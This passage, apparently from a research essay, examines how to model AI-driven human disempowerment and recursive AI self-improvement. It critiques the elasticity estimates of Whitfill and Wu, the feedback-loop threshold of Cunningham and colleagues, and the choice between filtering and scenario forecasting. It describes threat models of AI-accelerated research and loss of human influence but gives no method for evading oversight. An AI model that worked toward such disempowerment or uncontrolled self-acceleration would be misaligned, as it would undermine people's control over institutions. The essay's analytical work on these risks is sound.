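States that live on oil revenue provide some variation. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these states depend less on their citizens because they don't need to tax them. This supports the argument, but oil states differ from others in many ways, and they still need human police and officials. Researchers would have to extrapolate from oil states to a state that needs almost nobody.

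Even the direction of an effect can change. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. A filter trained on the early stages would estimate that automation raises wages. Allowing the parameter to drift would help the filter track the change, but only after wages had begun to fall. If some losses are effectively irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the correction could come too late.

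### Choosing the wrong intervention

A model may forecast the total loss accurately and still lead a government to choose the wrong policy. In the example with models A and B, freezing AI capability in year 6 holds the loss at 16% if A is right and achieves nothing if B is right. Reforms that halve the rate at which the loss feeds itself would reduce the year-10 loss from 64% to 32% if B is right, but if A is right, there is no such loop to weaken. A government cannot tell from the six years of data which policy is better, so if it trusts the better-known model, it is in effect guessing.

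Redistribution raises a similar problem. In a model of the economy alone, paying people an income from AI profits restores their spending power. If the model also includes how dependence on the state weakens citizens politically, the same payments could help economically but do harm politically. People may still need redistribution to survive, but the model must contain both effects before it can compare ways of paying for it.

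Taken literally, the stability condition of Bos and Bosi implies that AI content should replace conversation whenever people amplify errors. This conclusion assumes that only human communication amplifies errors, and it could be wrong if AI systems also make errors more persuasive.

### Feedback in AI research

The pace of AI capability growth affects the results of all these models, and it may have its own feedback loop, since AI can help improve AI. Researchers have more data on capability growth than on political influence, but the form of the equations still determines the result.

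*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra AI researchers could keep accelerating progress without more computing power. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. An elasticity of 2, for example, means companies use 2% more compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, so more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are.

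They estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One estimate treats compute as the input to research, and the other uses the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models.

| Input to research, besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
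| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Strong complements |

An elasticity cannot be negative in this economic model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates explain the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee. Under the first specification, companies were replacing labour with cheap compute. Under the second, they needed more compute because experiments had to keep up with larger models.

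The second specification explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the first, but this is weak evidence for it. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. The second specification also uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, so a close fit was almost inevitable. The assumed ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

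The first estimate is not very secure either. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across the checks, but under this one the baseline estimate no longer supports the conclusion that compute and labour are substitutes.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call those findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among their co-authors. They avoid choosing a full equation for AI research by measuring how strong the loop is at present. Its strength is the product of three elasticities:

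return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability

Progress can keep accelerating without more people or compute if the product exceeds 1. On their calibration, this requires each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, to increase the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they see evidence that this figure is rising.

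The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty. The return to research depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for the whole development process that range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale the higher rate is 1.8 times the lower. If nothing else in the calculation changed, that difference would be enough to move the result across the threshold or well away from it, depending on its direction.

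Measuring the loop's present strength is a sensible way to avoid an arbitrary equation, but forecasting also requires estimating how that strength will change. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are possible, in which AI speeds up one part of research until another part limits progress. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader abilities that affect the economy. Research could therefore accelerate without a matching loss of human influence elsewhere.

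*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fixes part of its model's form by assuming that different research tasks are complements. It also excludes bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, and acknowledges that it therefore can't show when they would prevent an explosion. New data could improve the model's parameters, but the model would still omit these bottlenecks.

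### What the earlier remedies could rest on

A discrepancy term would represent the effects of AI that the model leaves out, and it seems reasonable to assume that these are zero when nobody uses AI. As with O'Hagan's simple machine, this constrains the start of the curve but not the later stages. Even the sign of the term is disputed, since Jedlička expects the missing feedback to slow the process, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the forces that now slow it to weaken.

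Suppose the modeller treats both directions as equally likely and uses model B with an uncertain growth rate. For year 10, a range around 64% that reaches down to model A's 16% (a quarter of 64%) also reaches up to 256% (four times 64%). Capping the index at 100% removes the impossible values but still leaves a range of 16% to 100%. This may be an honest summary of the evidence, but it is little help to anyone choosing a policy.

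Experts could narrow the range by judging how much each omitted process would change the forecast. But if they disagree about whether resistance works, reporting one model with effective resistance and one without would be clearer than merging their answers into a single variance.

The observations are also hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular content that people create. But they warn that researchers often have no external reference point for how well a system serves people. Nobody knows how much lost influence a one-point fall in the labour share represents. GDP and household incomes could even be misleading, because they can rise while people lose relative influence over the economy.

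Adding indicators may not add much information. Ten indicators over six years give 60 numbers, but if all ten rise smoothly with AI capability, they can't separate models A and B any better than one can. Six years of data from ten countries with different adoption dates would be far more useful, even with one indicator per country.

A multi-model ensemble has the same limitation. Models A and B make identical forecasts while capability keeps doubling every two years, so the model weights stay where the modeller set them. With equal weights, their average forecast after a freeze is 40%, which neither model predicts.

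The three formal models on trust, cognition and distorted information track different quantities, so they do not form an ensemble as they stand. All three are also linear in the form analysed or simulated, so none can represent a response that levels off or suddenly strengthens at a threshold, which Lai and colleagues list as a limitation. A more useful ensemble would vary one feedback at a time, with versions for delayed effects, growing resistance and a recovery rate that falls as institutions need fewer people.

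### Filtering or scenarios

There is a good case for using such models only to explore scenarios. A filter produces a number and an uncertainty, and readers may take both as measurements even when the model's structure is a guess. Jedlička argues for branching scenarios because institutions and political choices can redirect the process. He also points out that people act on what they believe will happen. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could provoke resistance that prevents the disempowerment, or persuade people that resistance is pointless. Either way, publishing the forecast would change the system that the filter was calibrated on.

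But scenarios alone are too easy to protect from contrary evidence, because with enough branches almost any outcome matches one of them, and nobody has to say which have become less likely. Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to estimate the strength of AI's research loop, track it over time and extrapolate when it might cross the threshold. They call this "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Kulveit and colleagues also want to detect and quantify disempowerment, and regularly updated estimates could reveal a weakening recovery rate before it became obvious.

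The case for filtering is strongest for single links that researchers can observe repeatedly and check independently, such as how much AI raises a researcher's output or how many people firms still employ two years after adopting a system. The case is much weaker for a complete model of the economy, culture and the state, because a few annual indicators can't identify the loops between them. At present, a complete model seems better used for scenarios, with measured links where they exist and several alternative structures for the rest. Each scenario should include an observation that would count against it. For model B, that could be a loss that stops rising soon after a country stops expanding its use of AI.
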